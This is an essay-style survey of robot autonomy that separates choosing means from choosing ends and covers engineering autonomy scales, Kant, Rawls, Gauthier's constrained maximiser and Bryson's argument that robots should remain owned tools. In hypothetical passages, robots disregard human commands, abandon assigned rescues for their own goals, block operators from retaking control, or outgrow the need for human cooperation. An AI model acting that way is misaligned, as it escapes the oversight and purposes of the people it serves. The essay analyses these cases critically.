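# Should fully autonomous robots be built? Choosing means and choosing ends in robot ethics

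## Choosing the means and choosing the ends

Robot autonomy is the capacity of a robot to act without a person directing each of its movements. Robots with some autonomy already vacuum floors, drive passengers through cities and fly over battlefields, and philosophers, engineers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about how much more autonomy robots should be given. Much of the argument is about "fully autonomous" robots. Some writers use the phrase for a robot that works without supervision, while others use it for a robot that decides for itself what to work for. A robot can have either property without the other, and the reasons for and against building it depend on which it has.

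Suppose a mountain rescue service owns a drone. At first, a pilot flies it by hand and controls every turn and climb. Later, the service buys route-finding software. The pilot now types in the coordinates of a hut where a walker needs insulin, and the drone works out how to get there, going around a ridge or dropping below the cloud as conditions require. Now imagine a drone to which nobody gives a destination. It decides both where to fly and why. It might conclude that searching for lost walkers matters more than carrying insulin, or that mapping the glacier matters more than either, in which case it would map the glacier.

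The route-finding drone has autonomy of means, the capacity to decide how to reach a goal someone else has set. The imagined drone has autonomy of ends, the capacity to decide which goals to pursue. Both have decisional autonomy, which the hand-flown drone lacks. This broader term covers any capacity to choose among courses of action without a human making the choice, whether the choice concerns means, ends or both.

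### Executive and motivational autonomy

Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, drew this distinction in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). He wanted to know what in the internal design of an artificial agent (a program or machine that perceives its surroundings and acts on them) makes it autonomous, and he separated executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. The computer scientist Andrea Omicini restates the definitions in the lecture slides *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems* (2018). An agent has executive autonomy if, once it has a goal, it can achieve that goal by itself. It has motivational autonomy if it generates its own goals rather than having them imposed from outside. Executive autonomy is therefore autonomy of means, and motivational autonomy is autonomy of ends. Castelfranchi held that an agent with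 only executive autonomy is not really autonomous.

According to Omicini's summary, Castelfranchi holds that a fully autonomous agent in a society of other agents has goals that do not derive from anyone else's will, and can decide between them when they conflict. It may adopt a goal that someone else proposes, but only by choice, and only because it sees doing so as a way to achieve a goal of its own. Others cannot change its goals directly. They have to change its beliefs, and under what Castelfranchi calls the "Pascal law", promises and threats cannot do that. For example, a gunman can force a hostage to say that a bridge is safe, but not to believe it.

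An operator can redirect the route-finding drone by typing new coordinates, but would have to give the imagined drone a reason to change its goal. A rough practical test for autonomy of ends may therefore be whether someone can replace the machine's goal without convincing it of anything.

Any machine that plans has goals, but most of them are irrelevant to the test, because autonomy of ends concerns final goals, the goals by which a machine judges all its other goals and actions. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, sorted goals by where they come from. Evolution or a designer builds some of them in. An agent learns others, adopts others from orders and norms, and discovers still others by reasoning, as when a planner creates an intermediate goal on the way to a larger one. The route-finding drone creates intermediate goals all the time. To reach the hut,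 it must first clear the saddle between two peaks, though no one told it to fly to the saddle. If the pilot cancels the delivery, the drone drops the saddle from its plan, because its final goal is to deliver the insulin.

Engineers already build machines that revise their goals in mid-task. *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, an academic collection, covers goal reasoning, in which a system forms new goals to cope better with unexpected events, and describes software that manages the goals of a team of autonomous vehicles in this way. A rescue drone with such software might break off its delivery when it spots a distress flare. If the drone did this by applying its makers' ranking of lives in danger above routine deliveries, its makers would still have chosen the final goal, even though the drone appeared to choose an end.

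Harder cases come from machines whose makers supply something vaguer than a ranking. In *Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno trace an agent's goals to its motivations, meaning desires or preferences that give it reasons to act. In their example, greed is a motivation that specifies no particular state of affairs but may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. They define an agent as autonomous if it generates its goals from its own motivations, and they add that designers can guide the agent by choosing those motivations. A drone that derived every flight from a general concern for walkers, built in by its engineers, would satisfy this definition. The case for saying that it chose its ends would be weaker, since the engineers chose the concern. But people also start out with motives they did not choose, and philosophers dispute whether a machine could come to revise its final goals as people sometimes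 revise theirs.

Writers on robot autonomy use "weak" and "strong" in different senses. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, uses "weak autonomy" for choosing the means to external goals and "strong autonomy" for setting one's own goals and values, and links the strong kind to Kant's idea that a moral agent legislates for itself. Luck and d'Inverno also contrast a weak view with a strong one, but their weak view equates autonomy with independence from others, which comes in degrees and involves no particular claim about means. In Yamada's scheme, a weakly autonomous machine has perception, memory, some way of describing its situation, motor control, and a function that weighs all this and selects an action. To make the machine strongly autonomous, a designer would have to add a function that can rebuild this weighing process, and with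 it the machine's goals. In July 2025 Yamada judged that most task-specific systems still operated on externally defined goals.

### Autonomous from whom, and about what

"This drone is autonomous" is an incomplete statement, just as "the hut is to the north" is incomplete without saying north of what. Castelfranchi called autonomy a relational concept in 1995, and *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2003) expresses the relation as x is autonomous about μ with respect to y, where x is the agent, μ is the goal or matter, and y is another party. Verdiesen (2024), in a thesis on human oversight of autonomous weapons, gives the example of a drone (x) that decides on its route (μ) after an operator (y) has set the destination. The formula covers executive and goal autonomy, as well as what Castelfranchi and Falcone call social autonomy, the ability to carry out one's goals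 without other agents.

Under the full formula, a robot can be autonomous from one party and not from another. The rescue service's drone is autonomous about the route from its pilot, but not from whoever runs the navigation satellites, because it cannot plan without a position. Castelfranchi adds that the relation holds only in a given context. With a good enough map and camera, the drone could find its way by sight on a clear day without the satellites, but it would need them again in fog.

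The opposite of autonomy in this sense is dependence, the word that Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, use for an agent that needs its environment or other agents in order to reach a given goal. The two researchers have since written the idea out formally. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, define a task τ as a pair made up of an action and the goal that it serves. Agent i then depends on agent j for task τ, in context c and at time t, when two conditions hold together:

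ObjDep(i, j, τ, c, t) = LoPow(i, τ, c, t) and Pow(j, τ, c, t)

"Pow" means that an agent has the ability and the resources to do a task, and "LoPow" means that it lacks them. So the drone depends on its pilot for a task when the drone cannot do it and the pilot can. An agent with the power to do a task has a chance of success above some high threshold, and an agent without it has a chance below some lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, it is unsettled whether the agent has the power. A drone that recognises an injured walker in its camera images about half the time may well fall in this range.

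Because the relation holds task by task, people can do some tasks themselves and leave others to the machine. Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017), in a summary of advice from the French commission on research ethics in computing, describe a drone that navigates by itself while a human interprets the pictures from its camera. They also distinguish the operator, a professional who knows how the robot works and takes part in its decisions, from the user, who has no such knowledge. A passenger in a driverless taxi is a user. The car is autonomous from her in steering, braking and choosing lanes, though she picks the destination. It may still be far from autonomous from the company that runs the fleet. Grinbaum and colleagues ask whether a machine should ever be able to stop an operator from taking back control, for instance when stress or workload has impaired the operator's judgement. They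 leave researchers to specify when, if ever, that would be right. Under the formula, a machine with this power would have gained autonomy from its operator without acquiring any goals of its own.

### What engineers' scales measure

Engineers seldom specify who is autonomous, from whom, and about what. They mostly grade robots on a single scale, from a person doing everything to a person doing nothing. The best-known example is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which has six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) describes it as a measure of how far the driver has been removed from the driving. Even at Level 5, a person chooses the destination.

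The same point is clearer in a military scale that Omicini reproduces from a roadmap for American unmanned systems covering 2011 to 2036. Its four levels are "human operated", "human delegated", "human supervised" and "fully autonomous". The definition of the top level begins "The system receives goals from humans". A machine can therefore reach the top level without any autonomy of ends, and there is no higher level for a machine that has some.

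Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 research articles on human-robot interaction that had some form of the word "autonomy" or "autonomous" in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", without saying what it meant. Another 235 stated or implied a definition. Kim and colleagues sorted these definitions into six forms. The counts for the six forms add up to more than 235 because one article could use several.

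| Form of autonomy | What varies | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | 178 |
| Shared | How far human and robot both steer the robot's work | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides and learns | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How little of the behaviour people specified in advance | 18 |
| Physical | How freely the robot moves and powers itself | 4 |
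| Intentional | How far the robot directs its behaviour at a goal that it represents | 3 |

Three quarters of the articles that defined autonomy defined it by the absence of an operator. This is understandable, partly because employers and armies want robots in order to save on staff. The American roadmap gives "reduced reliance on human operators and analysts" as the goal of autonomy. Human involvement is also easy to observe. Some experimenters have counted how often someone touches the controls, or timed how long the operator can safely look away. It is much less clear how to measure the other forms of autonomy. Kim and colleagues consider counting the "if" statements in a robot's program as a gauge of non-deterministic autonomy, but they point out that the program would still determine what the robot did in each situation.

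Human involvement and the robot's own contribution are different quantities, and Kim and colleagues treat them as two separate dimensions. On the usual scales, one is the remainder of the other, so 90 per cent human means 10 per cent robot. But an operator can be closely involved with both a remote-controlled robot and a swarm of drones, even though the remote-controlled robot contributes almost nothing of its own and the swarm contributes a great deal. A robot that wanders at random has full operational autonomy, because no operator intervenes, even though it has no goal.

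The taxonomy still has no separate category for autonomy of ends. Intentional autonomy requires only that the robot represent a goal and direct its behaviour towards it, so a game-playing robot that picks its moves in order to win scores highly even though its programmer chose that goal. Kim and colleagues instead place the choice of ends under cognitive autonomy, which includes decisional autonomy and, within that, the ability to set goals as well as achieve them. They consider the ability to disregard human commands a particularly important case, but only one of the 500 articles used it.

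Lumping different kinds of autonomy together has already caused confusion in research. One experiment found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy increases, and another found that they trust it less. Kim and colleagues think both results may be right, because the first study appears to have varied how much a human intervened and the second how sophisticated the robot's mind seemed. If so, findings about robots that need little supervision may not apply to robots with purposes of their own.

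### Two senses of "fully autonomous"

"Full" autonomy has a reasonably clear meaning for operational autonomy, which is that human involvement falls to about nothing. Kim and colleagues find its meaning unclear for the other five forms in their taxonomy. Even so, people in ordinary debate use "fully autonomous" both for robots that operate with almost no human involvement and for robots that have ends of their own.

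The operational sense is best described as unsupervised operation, in which no human approves each decision or can stop it in time. The words "in time" are needed because some human can nearly always intervene eventually, but learning of a decision after its effects are irreversible is not supervision. Even at the American roadmap's top level, a person could still step in during an emergency or change the goals, but perhaps only after a significant delay.

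Supervision and the source of the final goal vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | People set the final goal | The robot sets its own final goal |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each decision or can stop it in time | A driverless car on trial with a safety driver; a weapon that an operator can override | An imagined self-directed robot in a laboratory whose staff can halt it |
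| No person approves each decision or can stop it in time | A driverless car with nobody at the wheel; an autonomous weapon once activated | An imagined self-directed robot at large |

The driverless car belongs on the left of the table however well it drives. Taking away the safety driver only moves it down.

Autonomous weapons also belong on the left. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* defines them as weapons that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. It calls weapons "semi-autonomous" if they are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "human-supervised" if an operator can override them. Like the scale for cars, all three definitions are based on the degree of human control, and none requires the weapon to have purposes. A commander who sends a weapon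 to destroy the radars in a certain valley has set the goal, and the weapon decides which radar to strike and when. This is autonomy of means, but the choice of means is not a minor one, because it can kill people.

Only the self-directed robot belongs on the right, and it is imaginary. Such a robot could in principle be supervised, because halting a machine is different from choosing its goals. This may look like a contradiction, since Luck and d'Inverno hold that strong autonomy is by definition impossible to control from outside. Kim and colleagues offer the comparison of a grounded child, who has lost some of her independence but can still want things and make plans. In the same way, a robot could have ends of its own while kept behind a locked door, with an engineer ready to switch it off.

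"Should fully autonomous robots be built?" is therefore two questions. The first is whether anyone should build robots that no person can stop in time, which is already an issue on roads and in wars. The second is whether anyone should build robots that set their own ends. Such robots may never exist. Someone can consistently welcome driverless taxis and oppose robots that set their own ends, or accept such robots under close watch and want a ban on autonomous weapons. Robots in the bottom right of the table raise both questions. Luck and d'Inverno see value in the flexibility that autonomy brings, but they warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in control of a tank or a missile.

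## Human autonomy in Kant and in social contract theory

The ancient Greeks called a city autonomous if it governed itself. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, traces the word's extension to persons to Immanuel Kant, who used it for a person's power to govern herself by reason. Later philosophers loosened the idea to cover anyone who lives by desires that are really her own. Anyone who asks whether a robot could be autonomous in the way people are therefore has to specify which kind of human autonomy they mean. Kant's version is very demanding, but the social contract tradition, which explains moral and political rules as terms people would agree to, includes a version that a route-finding drone comes close to meeting.

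### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant divides the commands of reason into hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative commands an action as a means to something else a person wills, while a categorical imperative commands an action whatever else the person wills. "Fly below the cloud if you want to reach the hut" is hypothetical. In Kant's view, "Do not make a promise you mean to break" is categorical because it applies even to a liar nobody will ever catch.

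Skill in finding means has nothing to do with whether the end is good. In Kant's example, a physician's rules for curing a man and a poisoner's rules for killing him serve their ends equally well. He adds that parents have their children learn all sorts of skills because they cannot foresee what the children will want in life, but commonly neglect to teach them which ends are worth having. The makers of a general-purpose robot are in much the same position, since software that can deliver insulin to a mountain hut can also deliver a bomb there.

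The route-finding drone works entirely with hypothetical imperatives. Each instruction from its planner has the form "to reach the hut, do this" and no longer applies if the pilot cancels the delivery. Kant observes that we can always escape such a precept by giving up the aim. Nothing in the planner helps determine whether anyone ought to take insulin to the hut, and a better planner would only find better routes. An agent with autonomy of means alone is therefore limited to hypothetical imperatives, however capable it becomes.

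An engineer could also give the drone an unconditional rule, such as never to fly over a crowd. But Kant holds that a morally good action must not only conform to the moral law but also be done for its sake. The drone keeps away from crowds only because its engineers made it do so.

The drone may not even follow hypothetical imperatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant thinks that willing an end involves choosing it or committing to it, not just desiring it. Someone who wills an end must either take the necessary means or give up the end. The drone can't give up the end as the pilot can, so it is probably more accurate to say that the pilot wills the end and the drone works out what her end requires.

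### A law of one's own making

A categorical imperative cannot depend on any particular end, which leaves it very little to command. Kant concludes that it can command only that people act on principles they could will as laws for everyone. He calls a person's own principle of action a maxim. It has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his test in four steps:

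1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on it as a matter of natural law.
3. Ask whether such a world is conceivable.
4. If it is, ask whether you could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

A man who borrows money by promising to repay it, when he knows he cannot, acts on a maxim that fails at the third step. If everyone lied whenever it benefited them, nobody would believe anyone's promises, so there would be no practice of promising for him to exploit. A maxim of never helping anyone passes this step, because a world without help is conceivable, but Kant thinks no rational person could will such a world.

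Kant also states the imperative as a command to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. People may still make use of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a taxi driver with a horse. A passenger may use either for transport, but she must treat the driver in a way he could rationally consent to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. She owes a driverless taxi no such treatment unless it, too, has ends of its own.

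Kant thought earlier moral philosophers had all failed because they took the moral law to come from outside the will, for example from human feeling or from God. People obey such a law only if they have some interest in doing so, such as gaining a reward or avoiding a punishment, so it can bind only those who have that interest. Kant concluded that each person is subject only to laws that she can regard as her own legislation and, at the same time, as legislation for everyone. This self-legislation is autonomy of the will. Its opposite is heteronomy, in which the will takes its law from something the person wants. Someone who avoids lying in order to protect her reputation acts heteronomously, even if she never tells a lie.

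Autonomy in Kant's sense is much narrower than autonomy of ends. If the imagined self-directed drone abandons a lost walker to map the glacier because it finds ice interesting, it has chosen its own end. But Kant would call its choice heteronomous, because the law it follows comes from its attraction to ice. To be autonomous in his sense, the drone would have to ask whether everyone could abandon people in need whenever something more interesting came along, and be able to act on the answer.

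Kant's test might not give a robot the same answer as a human being. He claims that the moral law holds for all rational beings. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his argument for the duty to help others relies on the claim that everyone by nature wills his own happiness. A person who wills a world where no one helps others undermines his own happiness, since he will sometimes need help. A robot that needed nothing and wanted no happiness could perhaps will such a world without contradicting itself. The command to treat humanity as an end might still require the robot to help, because Kant takes that command to include furthering other people's ends as far as possible.

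### Setting ends and having dignity

For Kant, rational nature differs from everything else because it sets itself an end. He calls this rational capacity "humanity" and applies his principle to every rational being, whatever its species. What a robot is made of does not exclude it from this definition.

Kant argues in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, part of his later *Metaphysics of Morals*, that others can compel me to do things that serve their ends, but only I can make something my end. A smuggler with a gun can make a pilot fly his cargo over the border, but he cannot make her adopt smuggling as her purpose. Castelfranchi's fully autonomous agent is similarly protected from having goals imposed on it, but the route-finding drone is not, so by Kant's standard the hut was never the drone's end.

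Kant holds that reason makes two ends into duties, one's own perfection and the happiness of others, so a free agent may not pursue whatever it likes. These duties are compatible with freedom because the agent imposes them on itself. Kant describes a man who will not give up a pleasure, no matter what he loses by it, but who gives it up at once, though reluctantly, on finding that it would make him neglect his sick father. Kant regards this man as free in the highest degree because he cannot resist the call of duty. A robot that was autonomous in Kant's sense would have fewer options than a machine that might pursue anything, which is what people usually imagine when they worry about robots with ends of their own.

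Kant also bases dignity on self-legislation. He says that a thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if nothing can. Skill and hard work have a market price, while keeping promises and being kind on principle have an inner worth. A rescue service can buy another drone if one crashes, but nothing can replace a walker who dies. Opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to dignity when they object to machines deciding whom to kill.

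Interpreters disagree about which capacity gives a being this status. On some readings, a being deserves respect if it can set and pursue ends rationally. On others, it must also be capable of morality, and the *Groundwork* supports these readings where Kant attributes dignity to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality". If a robot set its own ends but recognised no moral law, its makers might owe it respect on the first kind of reading but would not on the second.

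### Whether anyone can bind himself

A person who makes a law for himself can presumably repeal it. Bertea (2023), in *Is the autonomy of the will a paradoxical idea?*, presents this objection to self-legislation as a dilemma. If agents make their own norms, they can change them at will, so the norms do not constrain them. If there are norms that agents cannot drop, then agents do not control those norms, and obeying them is not self-legislation.

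Designers of a self-directed robot would face a practical version of this problem. A robot that could rewrite all its principles would not be bound by any of them for long, but if the designers locked some in place, the robot would be following the designers' law.

Bertea's reply draws on Christine Korsgaard's work on constitutivism, the view that some norms apply to us simply because we are agents. A chess player who drops the rule for moving bishops is no longer playing chess, and Bertea argues that an agent who drops certain norms of action similarly stops being an agent. These norms come from within the agent because they are part of agency itself, but no individual can change them. He presents this solution as conditional on accepting constitutivism, which he does not try to defend against its critics. If he is right, a robot that became a genuine agent would be subject to some norms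 that its engineers had not installed.

Those norms might still fall short of morality. Kant reasons that a will free from outside causes must operate by some law of its own, and he identifies that law with the categorical imperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a gap in this argument, since such a will might instead follow non-moral rules for achieving its ends efficiently. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant reversed the argument. He took it as a "fact of reason" that the moral law binds us and inferred that we are autonomous. John Hooker argues from Kantian premises that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical, so he needs some way to close the gap in the earlier argument.

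### Personal autonomy

In everyday use, "autonomy" usually means something less strict than self-legislation. A doctor who respects a patient's autonomy lets him decide by his own judgment, even if he does not will his decision as a law for everyone. Philosophers call this personal autonomy. On Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account, as Formosa presents it, a person acts autonomously if she acts on a desire that she wants to have. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing he had no craving does not act autonomously in this sense. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), likewise emphasises the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept or try to change them.

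Formosa calls theories of this type procedural because they define autonomy by how someone reaches a decision and place no limits on its content. A miser who examines his greed and approves of it is autonomous by Frankfurt's test, but heteronomous in Kant's terms, because the law he acts on comes from his desire for money.

The standard objection to procedural theories concerns a 1950s housewife who sincerely believes that a wife should obey her husband. She wants to have the desires she acts on, but her upbringing has left her unable to see what is wrong with them. Substantive theories, as Formosa calls them, therefore also require the right values. On some Kantian versions, a person is autonomous only if she acts from respect for the dignity of all rational agents, including her own. The housewife's subservience is not autonomous by this standard, but defenders of such theories must then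 justify their list of right values to people who reject it.

The same objection applies even more strongly to robots. Engineers could give a drone a desire to make deliveries and a second desire to keep the first. The drone would then have the structure that Frankfurt describes, even though its makers had designed every part of it. Formosa also mentions John Christman's test, under which a person's values count only if the person would not revise them after learning what had shaped them. A drone might pass this test merely because it lacked the ability to revise anything.

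Personal autonomy also depends on having options worth choosing between. Formosa borrows an example from Joseph Raz, in which a man trapped in a pit can choose only whether to eat, sleep or scratch his ear, and whether to do so now or a little later. He makes decisions all day but has almost no control over his life. A drone that picks among a thousand routes to the same hut is in a similar position.

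### Hobbes, Rousseau and Rawls

Social contract theorists disagree about how the parties to the contract reason, and so about how much autonomy they need. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes treats reason as purely instrumental. He compares thoughts to scouts and spies that find the way to the things we desire. People without a government live in fear of violent death, and they can work out that the way to escape it is to accept a common ruler, provided that others do the same. In Kant's terms, Hobbes's moral rules are hypothetical imperatives for anyone who wants to stay alive, so his contracting parties need only autonomy of means.

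In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues instead that people gain a kind of freedom from the contract. He writes that being driven by appetite alone is slavery, while obeying a law one prescribes to oneself is freedom. The citizens of a legitimate state make its laws together, so each of them obeys the law without obeying a master. Rousseau influenced Kant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Kant's idea of autonomy with a similar political comparison. A state is free when its laws express the will of its own citizens, and a colony is not, even if its foreign rulers give it good laws. By the same reasoning, a robot that got its principles from its engineers would not be autonomous, even if those principles were excellent.

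John Rawls combines social contract theory with Kant's idea of autonomy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own wealth, talents, religion or social position. In later work, including *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguishes the rational autonomy of these imagined parties from the full autonomy of real citizens. The parties try to secure the interests of the people they represent, and no prior principle of justice guides them. Citizens are fully autonomous when they understand the resulting principles and act on them in ordinary life out of a sense of justice.

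Religious freedom illustrates the difference. A party behind the veil supports it because the person she represents may belong to a minority faith, while a fully autonomous citizen supports it even though she knows she belongs to the majority.

A machine without ends of its own could perhaps serve as a party to Rawls's social contract, since it could search for the principles that best protect a given list of interests. Derek Leben has derived a collision rule for driverless cars from Rawls's contract. But calculating what the parties would choose does not make a machine a citizen, because Rawls's citizens can form, revise and pursue their own conception of a good life, and limit that pursuit to be fair to others.

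### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to derive morality without assuming a sense of justice or anything like Kant's moral law. He takes each agent's considered preferences as given and defines rationality as satisfying them as fully as possible. Morality then consists of the limits on self-interest that such agents would agree to and keep. The difficulty is to explain why such an agent would keep an agreement when breaking it would better satisfy its preferences.

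Suppose two rescue services in neighbouring valleys agree that their drones will share weather readings. Sending readings drains the battery, so each drone does best if it receives them and sends none. The table gives the payoffs, with the row drone's payoff first.

| | The other shares | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other drone shares, withholding brings 5 instead of 3, and if the other withholds, withholding brings 1 instead of 0. Gauthier calls an agent that always takes the better option a straightforward maximiser. A drone of this kind will withhold regardless of what the other does, so two of them get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by sharing.

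Gauthier's alternative is the constrained maximiser, which shares if it expects the other to share and otherwise withholds. When drones can see one another's dispositions perfectly, two constrained maximisers get 3 each. A constrained maximiser that meets a straightforward one withholds, and both get 1. The straightforward maximiser never gets 5, because no drone that can see its disposition will share with it. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because agents with that disposition do better by their own preferences.

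Real agents cannot see one another so clearly, and Gauthier assumes only that they are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and share, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. Every drone gets at least 1 unless someone fools it. A constrained maximiser gains 2 more when it recognises its own kind and loses 1 when it is fooled, while a straightforward maximiser gains 4 more when it fools someone. The average payoffs are therefore:

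Constrained: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

Straightforward: 1 + 4*rq*

Constraint is the better strategy when *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*). If half the population is constrained, successful recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as being fooled, and if only a tenth is constrained, more than 6.5 times as likely. Even if almost everyone is constrained, it has to be more than twice as likely. Gauthier's argument depends heavily on how well agents can recognise one another, and a cheat has a strong incentive to look like a constrained maximiser.

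### Danielson's artificial players

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson replaced Gauthier's imagined agents with computer programs. His players could examine one another's programs before they moved, which made their dispositions visible in a way that human dispositions are not. He could also introduce players Gauthier had not considered. The most important was the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only when this is necessary to get the other player's cooperation.

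The table uses the same payoffs as before and shows what each player scores against each type, including its own. The conditional cooperator corresponds to Gauthier's constrained maximiser.

| Player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
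| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The reciprocal cooperator scores highest because it exploits the unconditional cooperator. Otherwise it does exactly as well as the conditional cooperator. This exploitation is awkward for Gauthier because it suggests that agents who constrain themselves only because it benefits them will take advantage of anyone too trusting to retaliate. The totals also depend on which strategies are playing, so without the unconditional cooperator, the reciprocal and conditional cooperators tie.

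Recognition is still partly a problem for programs. If two conditional cooperators each wait to see what the other will do, neither ever acts. A program can avoid this by cooperating with any program whose text matches its own, but it will then reject equally trustworthy programs that are written differently. A robot that publishes its program also has to convince others that it is running that program.

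### What each theory demands of a robot

To qualify as a person in Kant's sense, a robot would need more than the ability to pick its own goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would have to regard itself as able to go beyond its instructions, use reason for more than logic and calculating means, and impose universal standards on itself. The entry says that nobody is close to building such a machine and that one might be hard to identify. Kant's arguments mainly concern how each of us must regard himself, and a machine could imitate a person's behaviour without regarding itself in any way.

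Rawls also requires autonomy of ends, since a citizen must be able to revise her idea of a good life. He adds that she must have a sense of justice. Gauthier requires much less. A party to his contract needs preferences, the ability to work out what satisfies them, and the ability to stick to a strategy. Its preferences can come from anywhere, including an engineer. Even the decision to become a constrained maximiser is a choice of means, because the agent accepts the constraint to get more of what it already wants. Danielson's players had no ends except the payoffs he gave them, but they could still keep agreements.

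Gauthier's argument depends on what the parties prefer and how they behave, not on where their preferences came from. One could object that a drone with its owner's preferences is not really a party to anything, because the rescue service makes the agreement and the drone carries it out, much as a company makes a contract through its lawyer. This objection does not affect the argument, since it concerns only the source of the drone's preferences.

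A more serious objection is that Gauthier's contract protects only those who have something to offer. Suppose one drone becomes able to take the other's readings without permission, so that it gets 4 even without an agreement. Sharing would bring it only 3, so it no longer has any reason to agree. Gauthier tries to limit this by ruling out bargains that start from gains made at other people's expense. But it is hard to see why a self-interested agent strong enough to keep such gains would accept the limit. Gauthier acknowledges that a morality based on mutual benefit does not cover animals or people with severe congenital disabilities.

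Kant's theory does not make moral status depend on strength, but it has trouble explaining the moral status of some of the same people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that human beings with the most severe cognitive disabilities may lack the capacities on which Kant bases dignity. Some of his defenders accept this and argue that we still have duties concerning such people. Others recommend assuming that every human being has full moral status unless there is very strong evidence to the contrary.

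Gauthier's theory could also exclude people who are not disabled, because his contract leaves out whichever party is too weak to matter to the other. At present that party would be robots, but if robots ever became powerful enough to do without human cooperation, the contract would exclude humans.

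## The case for robots that choose means but never ends

Gauthier's contract would exclude humans as a group only if robots became powerful and also had interests of their own. Several writers on robot ethics want to prevent robots from ever acquiring such interests. Engineers could make robots as skilled as they like at finding routes, nursing patients or running a household, but the robots would remain instruments because people would still decide what the skills were for.

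### People decide what robots are

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made the best-known case for this view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own, and she thinks it would be wrong to build a robot that was a person. She points out that robots exist only because people decide to make them. Whoever makes a robot also determines its goals, either by writing them in or by specifying how it will reason or learn. Bryson grants that an autonomous robot by definition has motives and makes decisions, but its makers chose those motives and designed how it decides.

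Bryson (2016) argues in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that the moral status of robots is a different kind of question from the moral status of an octopus. People can only adjust their treatment of an octopus to suit the animal, but they can also design a robot to suit the treatment they want to give it. They therefore have to decide what moral status robots should be built to deserve, as well as what status to grant them.

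Bryson then asks who would benefit if engineers built robots that were moral patients, meaning beings to whom others owe duties. She finds little benefit for humans beyond flattering the makers, though she concedes that moral status might one day offer a simpler way to control very complex machines. The robots themselves might have to compete with humans for resources, long for higher status and fear injury or humiliation. Leaving all this out harms no robot, unless beings that nobody has built have a right to exist. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

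A shorter version of the argument relies on ownership. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, agrees with a critic that nobody should own a moral subject, but argues that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects. The claim that people will own whatever they manufacture is the weakest part, since a legislature could ban the ownership of certain robots, just as legislatures abolished slavery. But Bryson presents it as a political and economic reality, and a company that had spent a fortune on a machine would probably resist setting it free.

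She places demanding duties on builders, who must make robots that their owners owe nothing. They should back up a robot's memory continuously, mass-produce its body, avoid a human shape where they can, and give owners access to its program. Nobody at a burning house should hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot. A rescue crew that had to abandon its drone in a storm to reach a hiker should lose only replaceable hardware.

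Builders should also leave out suffering. A robot whose path is blocked can plan a way around the obstacle without feeling frustrated. Bryson thinks she can therefore stay agnostic about whether machines could be conscious, because designers can avoid motives that involve suffering. But this assumes that designers know which motives those are. Bales points out in *Against Willing Servitude* that, on some prominent theories, consciousness arises from certain cognitive or information-processing capacities. If one of these theories is right, engineers might create a conscious machine while trying only to build a better planner. Bryson sees no evidence that advanced intelligence requires pain or social striving, but if someone showed that it did, she would want society to stop and decide how much agency to permit.

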